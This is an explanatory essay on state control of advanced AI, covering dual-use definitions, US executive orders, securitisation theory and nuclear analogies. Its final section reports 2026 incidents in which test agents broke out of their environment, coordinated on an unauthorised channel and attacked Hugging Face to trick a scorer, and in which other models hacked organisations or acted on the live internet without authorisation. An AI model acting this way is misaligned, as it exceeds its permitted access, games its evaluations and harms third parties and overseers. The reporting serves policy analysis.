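# State control of advanced AI: national security arguments and open science

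## Dual use, frontier models and the forms of state control

State control of advanced AI is any government power over the development, release or use of the most capable AI systems. It ranges from disclosure requirements to public ownership. Governments defend it mainly on grounds of national security. Many officials see a system that can find vulnerabilities in other people's software, or guide a novice through making a pathogen, as a strategic technology that the state cannot leave to the market. Critics respond that AI research grew through open publication and the movement of scientists between countries, and that controls on models can restrict both. Controls also help determine which companies and agencies hold the most capable systems.

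Much of the argument takes place in Washington because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies. Congress has yet to settle it. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers in early December 2026 were circulating proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch", but there was no consensus on which could become law. Meanwhile, the executive branch has acted without Congress, through presidential orders, a letter to a single company and a voluntary accord with the industry.

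### Two meanings of dual use

Both sides of the argument rely on the phrase "dual use", which has two meanings. In arms control, it describes technology intended for civilian use that can also serve military purposes, as Lentzos explained in *Dual use in biology and biomedicine* (2015). The later meaning distinguishes beneficial uses from harmful ones, whoever the user is. *Limits of Dual Use* (2018), by a University of Pennsylvania ethicist in Issues in Science and Technology, dates that meaning to the years after 2001, when Australian researchers had inadvertently made a mousepox virus with 100 per cent lethality.

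Nuclear physics gives a clear example of dual use in the civilian and military sense. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form to separate the slightly lighter isotope, uranium-235, from the heavier one. Uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 can fuel a power station, and an operator who continues to about 90 per cent has material for a bomb. A government with a nuclear arsenal will call its own bomb legitimate, so "harmful" does not distinguish the military use from the civilian one. Such a government wants authority over who owns centrifuges, which is why The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* treats dual use in this sense as a matter of control.

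The mousepox virus illustrates the other meaning of dual use, in which research has both beneficial and malign uses. Studying lethal viruses helps scientists prepare countermeasures, but a smallpox strain as lethal as the mousepox could clearly be used for harm. The Pennsylvania ethicist argues that its military uses are less clear, because nobody can control such a weapon after releasing it. It might suit an apocalyptic cult better than an army. Military uses can also be beneficial, as with a drug that relieves soldiers' post-traumatic stress.

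Both meanings of dual use apply to cryptography, but they divide people differently. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, US cybersecurity officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use, though these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) separately told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, some of which also secure ordinary websites. Military and civilian users can depend on the same mathematics, so there is hardly any distinction between them here. The distinction that matters is between these users and eavesdroppers, and a newly found weakness helps whichever side acts on it first.

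The meaning given to "dual use" affects policy. Export controls suit centrifuges, because a government can block their shipment to a given country. A published method can do harm at home as easily as abroad, and the US National Academies rejected export controls for dual-use research in the life sciences in reports of 2004 and 2017.

### Why a model is harder to classify than a centrifuge

A centrifuge has one function, and inspectors can count centrifuges and measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium. They have no comparable measure for a general-purpose AI model. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) regard information technology as dual-use in both senses, and skill at finding software flaws illustrates this. Given a program's code, a model traces how the program handles its inputs, locates a place where an unexpected input makes it misbehave, and perhaps writes a test to confirm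 the flaw. A bank's security team and a criminal gang want the same work done up to this point, and their uses differ only afterwards, when the team repairs the code and the gang writes an attack.

President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), covers both offensive and defensive uses of AI in cybersecurity. Its definitions include automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities among the abilities that make a model dangerous. In the same order, Biden instructs the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try out AI for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in government systems. President Donald Trump's order of June 2, 2026 also covers both uses. It sets up testing to identify models with strong cyber abilities and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate.

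The Conversation describes a third, less discussed meaning of dual use that fits this case well, in which the same work can serve offence or defence. In Project Clear Vision, from 1997 to 2000, American researchers rebuilt Soviet bomblets for spreading biological agents. The United States said it wanted to protect Americans from an attack, but the work might have violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Whether it did depended largely on intent, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the hardware.

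One response is to call every capable model dual use, but then the label doesn't distinguish between them. Philosophers have faced this problem before. *Concept of Dual Use* sets out a narrow definition, in which the harm must come through weapons of mass destruction, and a wider one that includes any large-scale harm, and it favours the wider one. *A note on the definition of “dual use”* (2009) proposes classifying things by people's actual capacity and willingness to misuse them, rather than by the mere possibility of misuse. This seems more useful for AI models because it shifts attention from the software to the people who can access it, and their number depends on how the developer releases the model.

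### Weights, access and two ways round a safeguard

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label as newer ones appear. The model consists of its weights, billions of numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, as the legal scholar Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Thieves and foreign intelligence services would therefore want the weights.

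With hosted access, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, and users send questions over the internet and receive only the answers. The developer can screen requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with its two newest models in June 2026 after a government order. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls, because anyone may download the weights and the developer cannot recall copies on other people's machines.

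Hosted access also has weaknesses. Users can jailbreak a model by wording a request so that the model gives an answer its safeguards should have blocked. They can also distill it by training another model on its answers, so that the other model acquires some of its abilities. Distillation requires many answers but no access to the weights, so it can happen even when a company keeps its weights secure.

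### The 2023 definition and its threshold

Biden's order turned the loose idea of a dangerous general-purpose model into a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". Part of the definition in the Federal Register is descriptive. The model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (that is, from raw material without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The other part concerns danger. The model must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives these examples:

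- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

A model with safeguards against dangerous requests still counted as dual-use, which was sensible because people often get around safeguards. The category's weapons and cyber examples rest on the contrast between beneficial and harmful uses. Despite its name, the category has little to do with the line between civilian and military use. Evasion of human control fits neither meaning of dual use well, because a model that deceives its overseers need not be serving anyone's purpose.

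The thresholds for computing power were in a separate reporting provision, not in the definition, and applied until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster in one data centre that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological threshold in under seventeen minutes.

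A threshold of 10^26 operations is attractive because a company can calculate a model's training compute in advance, before anyone can test what the model does. But training compute is an imperfect measure of ability. Someone could distil a strong model into a smaller one that stays far below the threshold and keeps some of the dangerous skills.

Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to expose its faults. These provisions gave the government information but no power to forbid a training run or a release.

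Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with the other orders and memoranda among the 78 listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that certain tasks in the June 2026 order resemble those in the 2023 order, but that the emphasis has shifted from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

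### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

The forms of state control differ in how much of the developer's judgement the state can replace. Disclosure requirements replace none of it, because the state decides only who must report, what they must report and when. The 2023 reporting duty was a disclosure requirement, as is the mandatory incident reporting that Congress is now discussing.

Under voluntary testing, government staff run the model themselves. They decide what to test for and what to conclude, and they can ask for changes, but the developer may decline to take part or release the model over their objections. The June 2026 order is voluntary as written, since the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Whether it is voluntary in practice is disputed, and depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. The law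 firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards that everyone must meet in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describe a de facto licensing system that already exists. The Foundation's evidence is the withdrawal of an Anthropic model and the apparent restriction of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. That is good evidence of pressure on two companies, but it does not establish a rule that binds every developer. Outsiders could not check for such a rule in September, because the White House had not released the framework it finalised in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

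Licensing reverses the default by requiring a company to get the state's approval, possibly with conditions, before it trains or releases a model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for something close to this. He wanted the government to have the power to block models that present unacceptable risks, based on third-party assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write meaningful standards and a defined process. A licensing law with these safeguards and standards would constrain officials as well as companies.

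Access restrictions let the state decide which nationalities, countries and organisations may use an existing model. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, which barred foreign nationals from two models, is the clearest case so far. Ranking restriction above licensing is debatable, since a licensing law would bind many more developers. But restriction can take a product away from people who already depend on it, and the state can impose it without publishing criteria.

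Direction means that the state decides what a developer makes, for whom and in what order. Its mild form is a contract, in which the government sets terms as a customer and the company can refuse them if it can do without the business. Under emergency powers, the company cannot refuse. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect information, also allows the government to put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, so it could support one of the strongest forms of control.

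Under state ownership, the government, not a private developer, decides what to train, who may work on it, and whether to tell the public that the model exists. The United States once took this approach to nuclear material, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made government property. None of the leading American AI developers is state-owned.

The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026 involves less state control than any level on the scale, because it gives the government a promise but no decision-making power. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal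 controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### State control and centralised capability

State control over developers is distinct from centralised capability, which means that one project, or a few organisations under one authority, hold the strongest systems. A government that licensed twenty competing developers would have firm control over them, but capability would remain dispersed. If one private company held the world's best model without government oversight, capability would be concentrated with hardly any state control. A single national project would combine state control with centralised capability.

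State control can still change who develops advanced AI and who can use it. An expensive licence would drive out small developers. Letting selected "trusted partners" use a restricted model before the public may create what Ropes & Gray describes as a tiered system, in which some companies get the most capable models first. The number of developers would then stay the same, but fewer people could use their best models.

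### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the definition of a dual-use foundation model and the reporting threshold.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes it.
- December 11, 2025: Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, as Ropes & Gray recounts.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing of frontier models.
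- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, and the company withdraws both for everyone.
- August 2026: The White House finalises its testing framework without publishing it.
- September 29, 2026: The White House unveils an executive order on "super intelligence", its official word for AI, and the industry accord.
- December 3, 2026: Officials and the accord's signatories set dates for auditors and internal controls.

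## How AI risk came to be described as a national security matter

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. By the middle of 2025 both had dropped "safety" from the name. On September 30, 2026, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told CNBC that "super intelligence is a national security issue", as Asianet Newsable reported. Scholars of international relations call this change securitisation, in which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. People may then accept measures for national defence that they would refuse as product regulation.

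### Securitisation theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). At the end of the Cold War, scholars were arguing over whether security studies should stick to armies and war or also cover poverty, migration and the environment. According to Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory*, Wæver feared that adding such topics would expand the subject endlessly. He asked instead how an issue becomes a security problem.

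His answer drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them. A couple who say "I do" at their wedding are not reporting a marriage, they are making one. On Wæver's account, a minister who calls migration a security threat appears to report a fact but is also claiming a right to use unusual powers against it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the process as the 1998 book defines it:

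1. A securitising actor declares a threat. This is usually someone in authority, such as a minister, though lobbyists and pressure groups can do it too.
2. The actor names something whose survival is at stake, the "referent object". It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or a species.
3. An audience accepts the claim. The audience may be the whole public or a smaller group of political, economic or military leaders.
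4. The government takes an exceptional measure that normal rules and procedures would have ruled out.

A declaration that something is a security threat is only a "securitising move" until an audience accepts it. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) sets out three conditions that the Copenhagen authors thought would help a move succeed: the speaker follows the usual pattern of security talk, with its appeals to survival and urgency; the speaker holds a position of authority; and the alleged threat has features that make it easier to raise alarm.

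Critical Legal Thinking points out that road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks. Governments leave road deaths to ordinary policy, but since September 2001 they have answered terrorism with mass surveillance, suspended civil rights and war. Buzan and his colleagues mostly disapprove of securitisation, because it cuts debate short and strengthens whoever already holds power. They prefer "desecuritisation", which returns an issue to ordinary political bargaining.

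### Criticisms of the theory

The audience is the least developed part of the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) collects criticisms that the founders never specified who the audience is or how a researcher would know that it had agreed. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but obtained Parliament's formal agreement, so whether he had securitised Iraq depends on which audience counts. Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change gradually.

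Stritzel finds a deeper inconsistency in the theory. In some passages its founders treat saying "security" as the whole act, so the audience hardly matters. In others they describe a negotiation between speaker and audience. He also asks what acceptance could mean when the speaker is a dictator, which makes the theory awkward to apply to China.

Other researchers doubt that speeches and emergencies are the right things to study. Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services can turn an issue into a security matter through databases and daily routines, without a dramatic announcement. Balzacq and his co-authors cite work on the waiting zones that governments created inside airports through ordinary laws. On this view, the absence of an emergency measure doesn't show that securitisation has failed. Their review also finds that researchers have mostly studied successful cases, so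 they know less about why attempts fail.

Securitisation theory also faces political objections. Lene Hansen argues that focusing on powerful speakers can overlook people who are in danger and cannot speak about it. Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit accuse the Copenhagen School of racism, which its members vehemently dispute. Mainstream critics complain that the theory does not take real threats seriously enough, while some climate scholars want governments to securitise climate change to mobilise resources. The theory explains how people come to see a threat but leaves open whether the threat exists, so evidence that officials have securitised AI would not show that they are wrong about the danger.

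### Four cases, 2025 to 2026

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers, the securitising actors in this case, spoke of protecting the public from AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime. They also removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites their announcement, titled "Tackling AI Security Risks to Unleash Growth and Deliver Plan for Change". This was a mild securitising move at most, because ministers offered security together with growth rather than claiming that the country's survival was at stake. No exceptional measure followed, and the institute continued to test models by agreement with their developers.

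In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name does not contain the word "security", unlike that of the British institute, though people often pair the two renamings. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he gave the centre the job of testing AI for risks to national security. The centre's work moved towards security, and again no exceptional measure followed.

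President Trump's order of September 29, 2026 made "super intelligence" the executive branch's official term for AI. The term can make the stakes seem higher without declaring AI a threat. A few days later, Trump emphasized opportunity, saying that many people thought the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". The accord that accompanied the order was voluntary, so it imposed no exceptional measure.

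Clayton's statement the next day came closest to the pattern in the theory. He held high office, used the words "national security", and described a danger to the United States if it backed away while other countries went on developing AI. But he concluded that the government should not pause development. He said that consumer-protection law, product-liability law and the Justice Department could already deal with AI's harms, and he compared the task with aviation, where the government had promoted flying and safety together. Trump then put him in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to carry out an ordinary political procedure, a review of the risks and existing laws.

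Clayton used security to argue against restriction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this kind of argument, which turns a policy choice with several legitimate answers into a yes-or-no question of national survival. According to the theory, security talk should expand what the state may do, but in Clayton's case it narrowed the options, because a pause would itself have been an exceptional measure.

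On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, a step close to an exceptional measure. The order came in a letter to one company, more than three months before Clayton's interview, and relied on existing export law. Researchers who study administrative practice would recognise the pattern, since officials needed no speech or emergency statute to act.

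### What the policy texts show

A count of words in official documents could test whether governments describe AI as a security matter more often than they used to. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, come nearest to one. They compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, among them the EU's AI Act and Biden's 2023 order. They moved a window of 15 terms along each set of texts, counted how often two terms fell within the same window, and scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

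NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms occur together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they always occur together.

In the European texts, "safety" is most closely associated with "health" (0.517). In the American texts, it is associated with "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is most closely associated with "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things: Europe for a product to certify, the United States for a system to make reliable, and China for a social order to keep stable.

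Their figures also show that officials connected safety with security less closely in the American texts, where the pair scores 0.154, than in the European ones, where it scores 0.319. In the American set, 280 windows contain "safety", 285 contain "security" and 67 contain both. The score implies about 2,000 windows in all, so chance alone would have produced about 40 with both words (280 × 285 ÷ 2,000), and the American link is therefore real but weak.

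The American sample is very small, however. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 windows, which is what a single occurrence produces when the window is 15 terms long. The finding that American officials understand safety as an engineering property therefore depends on a couple of sentences. The paper also pools its three years and does not measure change between them, and Guo and Zhang themselves call for a longer study.

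Researchers could eventually use *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) to test whether governments increasingly describe AI as a security matter. It has a scale for rating how far a policy text is concerned with national security, on which export controls and cyber defence each carry 15 per cent of the weight. It rates testing, incident reporting and audits separately, which would help to distinguish a change in what policies cover from a change in what they are called. For now, the claim that there is such a trend rests on the sequence of events since 2023.

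### Five explanations

That sequence has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The table lists the evidence that would count for and against each.

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capabilities grew | New controls follow test results and target the abilities that testers found | Officials use the same language before models have the abilities |
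| Security language survived a change of government and safety language did not | A new government drops the word "safety" but keeps or revives the tasks | The tasks disappear along with the word |
| Rivalry with China | Controls single out China, and ease when relations improve | Controls fall equally on allies |
| Developers' commercial interest | Companies invoke security when it brings contracts or lighter rules | Companies ask for rules that would cost them money |
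| Agencies' interest in new powers | Agencies seek more authority than the stated threat requires | Agencies turn down powers they could have had |

The change of government in Washington best explains the new vocabulary of 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order, but his own order of June 2026 brought back some similar tasks with the emphasis on security. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" who would turn AI into a weapon. Britain's government had changed in July 2024, but the new ministers kept the name "Safety Institute" until February 2025, days after Vance's speech. The timing suggests that the change in Washington mattered more than the one in London, but it is the only evidence for that.

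Growing capabilities better explain the controls of 2026. The June order targets cyber abilities, and it followed within months of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities. The explanation fits 2023 less well, because Biden's order that year already listed weapons design and automated cyberattacks although models were far weaker. But officials can reasonably prepare for an ability before it arrives, so this early language is only weak evidence against the explanation.

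Rivalry with China explains why security is used as an argument for developing AI quickly. Clayton made that argument, and the Energy Department has posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* recounts. The rivalry explains less well why the letter to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. A government worried only about China could have limited the ban to Chinese nationals, unless it thought a general ban was easier to enforce.

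The evidence on commercial interest is mixed. When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, companies appealed to national security to support quite different policies. In a submission quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Amazon argued that "technological dynamism and open markets" would serve national security best. A large cloud provider would also want these for business reasons. Anthropic invoked national security in the same consultation, but in June 2026 it lost the use of its two newest models because of a security order.

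In June 2026 David Sacks, the investor whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused AI developers of inviting nationalisation with their own warnings. If he is right, the warnings are bad commercial strategy, because the owners of a nationalised company lose control of it. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that developers exaggerate danger for profit, unless they misjudged how the government would react. The same month, Dario Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models, which is well short of nationalisation.

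The explanation that agencies want new powers has the least support so far. Wæver argued that people in power can always try to securitise an issue to gain control over it. The classified threshold in the June order and the unpublished testing framework give officials discretion that outsiders cannot check. Yet the order disclaims any licensing power, and Clayton, whose office might gain much from new authority, said existing laws were adequate. The task force's recommendations will be a better test because they will show whether the agencies ask for more powers.

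### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who want to convey the danger of AI often compare it with the atomic bomb, which lets them suggest that survival is at stake without explaining why. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds this comparison throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, a few months after a congressional commission proposed an AI programme modelled on the original project.

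*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works support very different policies. Some propose an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and others propose domestic regulation like that of nuclear power stations. *Chips for Peace*, modelled on President Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace*, proposes that participating states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and deny essential inputs to countries that stay outside.

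*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adapts nuclear deterrence to AI. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in return. The paper's counterpart is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which neither rival power makes a bid for dominance because the other could sabotage its AI infrastructure. The comparison with nuclear weapons can support racing ahead, deterring a rival or agreeing a treaty with it, so it cannot settle which of these a government should choose.

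The nuclear analogy also fails in several ways. The US government ran the Manhattan Project, whereas the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are private, as Poneman (2024) observes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models that spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. A state that learns how to build a bomb still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, but one that downloads a model's weights already has the finished model.

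Civilian use gives AI developers a reason to spread the technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI companies make money by reaching as many customers as possible, whereas nobody sells atomic bombs to the public. It also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old, crude one transforms its position. AI's strategic value is a matter of degree, so there is no single threshold that a treaty could stop countries from crossing.

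Advanced chips are the closest counterpart to fissile material. They are physical objects that few companies can make, so governments can control the supply. Hatz reports that the researchers who developed this parallel see two limits to it. Chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and the release of trained weights has no nuclear equivalent. Controlling chips can slow a rival who wants to train a new model, but it cannot recall a model that people have already copied. Baker, one of the authors Hatz reviews, is more hopeful about verification. He thinks that if inspectors concentrated on hardware, they could reduce the difficulties to a level that arms control has handled before.

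Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the comparison fails. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will probably not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead. This argument is a good defence of scholars, who examine how the two technologies differ, but a weaker defence of officials who invoke the bomb to win support for a policy they have already chosen.

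Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons helpful on one point, the danger of leaving an enormous decision to one person. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions when users turn it to malicious ends. The same danger would arise if the government took release decisions away from company heads and gave them to the president, so the comparison does not favour the state over the company. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to their use.

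### Race rhetoric

Talk of a Manhattan Project for AI also implies that an enemy is close to catching up. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers of this race language and of the race itself. The rhetoric can do harm even if there is no race, because it discourages cooperation and careful debate. A real race may lead competitors to neglect safety. Winning would also be dangerous because it would concentrate power in the winner's hands. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how much such language had changed any government's decisions.

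The original Manhattan Project shows that belief in a race can persist after the facts have changed. Americans feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). His advisers expected the weapon to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The American programme did not deter a German bomb, and it brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

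Most scholars in Hatz's review do not call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but they accept that military uses of AI could produce one. One model in the review suggests that a race is most dangerous between closely matched competitors, and that spending on safety can even raise the risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

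The German precedent fits China only in part. Germany had abandoned its rush to build an atomic bomb and kept its work secret, whereas Chinese companies compete openly and publish the weights of many of their strongest models. Foreigners can test those models and estimate how far ahead or behind they are. They have much less evidence of what the Chinese state intends to do with AI, and intentions were what the United States misjudged about Germany in the 1940s.

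## The argument from catastrophic risk to state control

The case for state control of AI is scattered through essays, bills and interviews. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Some models enable people to do mass harm, or may act outside their developers' control.
2. Society cannot rely on competing developers to hold such models back.
3. The state has authority, intelligence and legitimacy that companies lack.
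4. State control can contain the dangerous capability.
5. The state's errors and abuses would cost less than the harm it averts.

The conclusion that the state should control the most capable models follows only if no milder measure would avert the same harm. Much of the disagreement concerns this unstated assumption. Someone can accept the first two premises and still prefer liability law or better computer security to government licensing.

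### Mass harm and loss of control

Premise 1 combines two dangers that call for different remedies. In misuse, a person with bad intentions gets help from a model, so the remedy is to restrict who may use the model or what it will answer. In loss of control, the model does something nobody asked for, possibly before the developer has released it to anyone.

In one case of misuse, which Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* relays from the Washington Post, militants in Yemen used the coding tools of Claude, Anthropic's model, while developing guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude refused many of their requests but answered others. When a guided rocket failed its test, they went back to Claude for help finding the fault. The case shows that violent people will test safeguards and that safeguards sometimes fail, but it is not an instance of mass harm, because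 the militants never got a working weapon.

For mass harm, the argument still depends on forecasts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September 2026, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, and misaligned ones pursue goals their developers did not intend.

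In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech complains of a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps to build better AI. Another critic, Giansiracusa, thinks the growing share of code written by AI shows little more than that AI is a helpful tool. These are fair doubts about how fast models will improve, but premise 1 requires only models that have dangerous skills and sometimes act against instructions, not runaway improvement. The developers reported several such models in 2026.

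### The developers' record in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the findings of OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned.

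OpenAI took a week to notice its agents' role in the attack. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 20, it found evidence that its agents were responsible. The damage was small. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed some private data, but OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected.

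Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. The rate is low, but a developer that performs hundreds of thousands of runs should expect several incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment that gave the models internet access, and adds a fourth case from the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In all four cases, the testers deliberately ran the models without their cyber safeguards to measure what they could do. Members of the public would not have had those versions. Even so, Anthropic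 conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI kept a significant number of jobs involving its Astra models on hold until they met a stricter security standard.

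These pauses show that developers sometimes restrain themselves, since two fierce rivals gave up training time, apparently without a government order. They are weaker evidence against premise 2, which is about whether developers restrain themselves reliably. The pauses came after the breaches and covered only part of the work, and each company decided for itself when to resume. They also happened at around the same time, so neither company lost much ground to the other. A harder test would be for one developer to stop while its rival carried on.

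Anthropic used to promise something like that. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that drops a promise because of its competitors' position has more or less stated premise 2 itself, though there is a respectable argument for flexible commitments. Amodei argues in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that with a fixed list of requirements, minor ones can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks. In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely, but the company would make that judgement itself.

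Financial incentives push in the same direction. An essay in Common Dreams points out that shareholders can lose only what they have invested, which makes sense when insurance or compensation can cover the harm a company does. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. If a company of that size risked $20 trillion of damage to other people, its owners could lose at most a tenth of that. The essay also cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, so the company would owe over $400 billion even if it paused.

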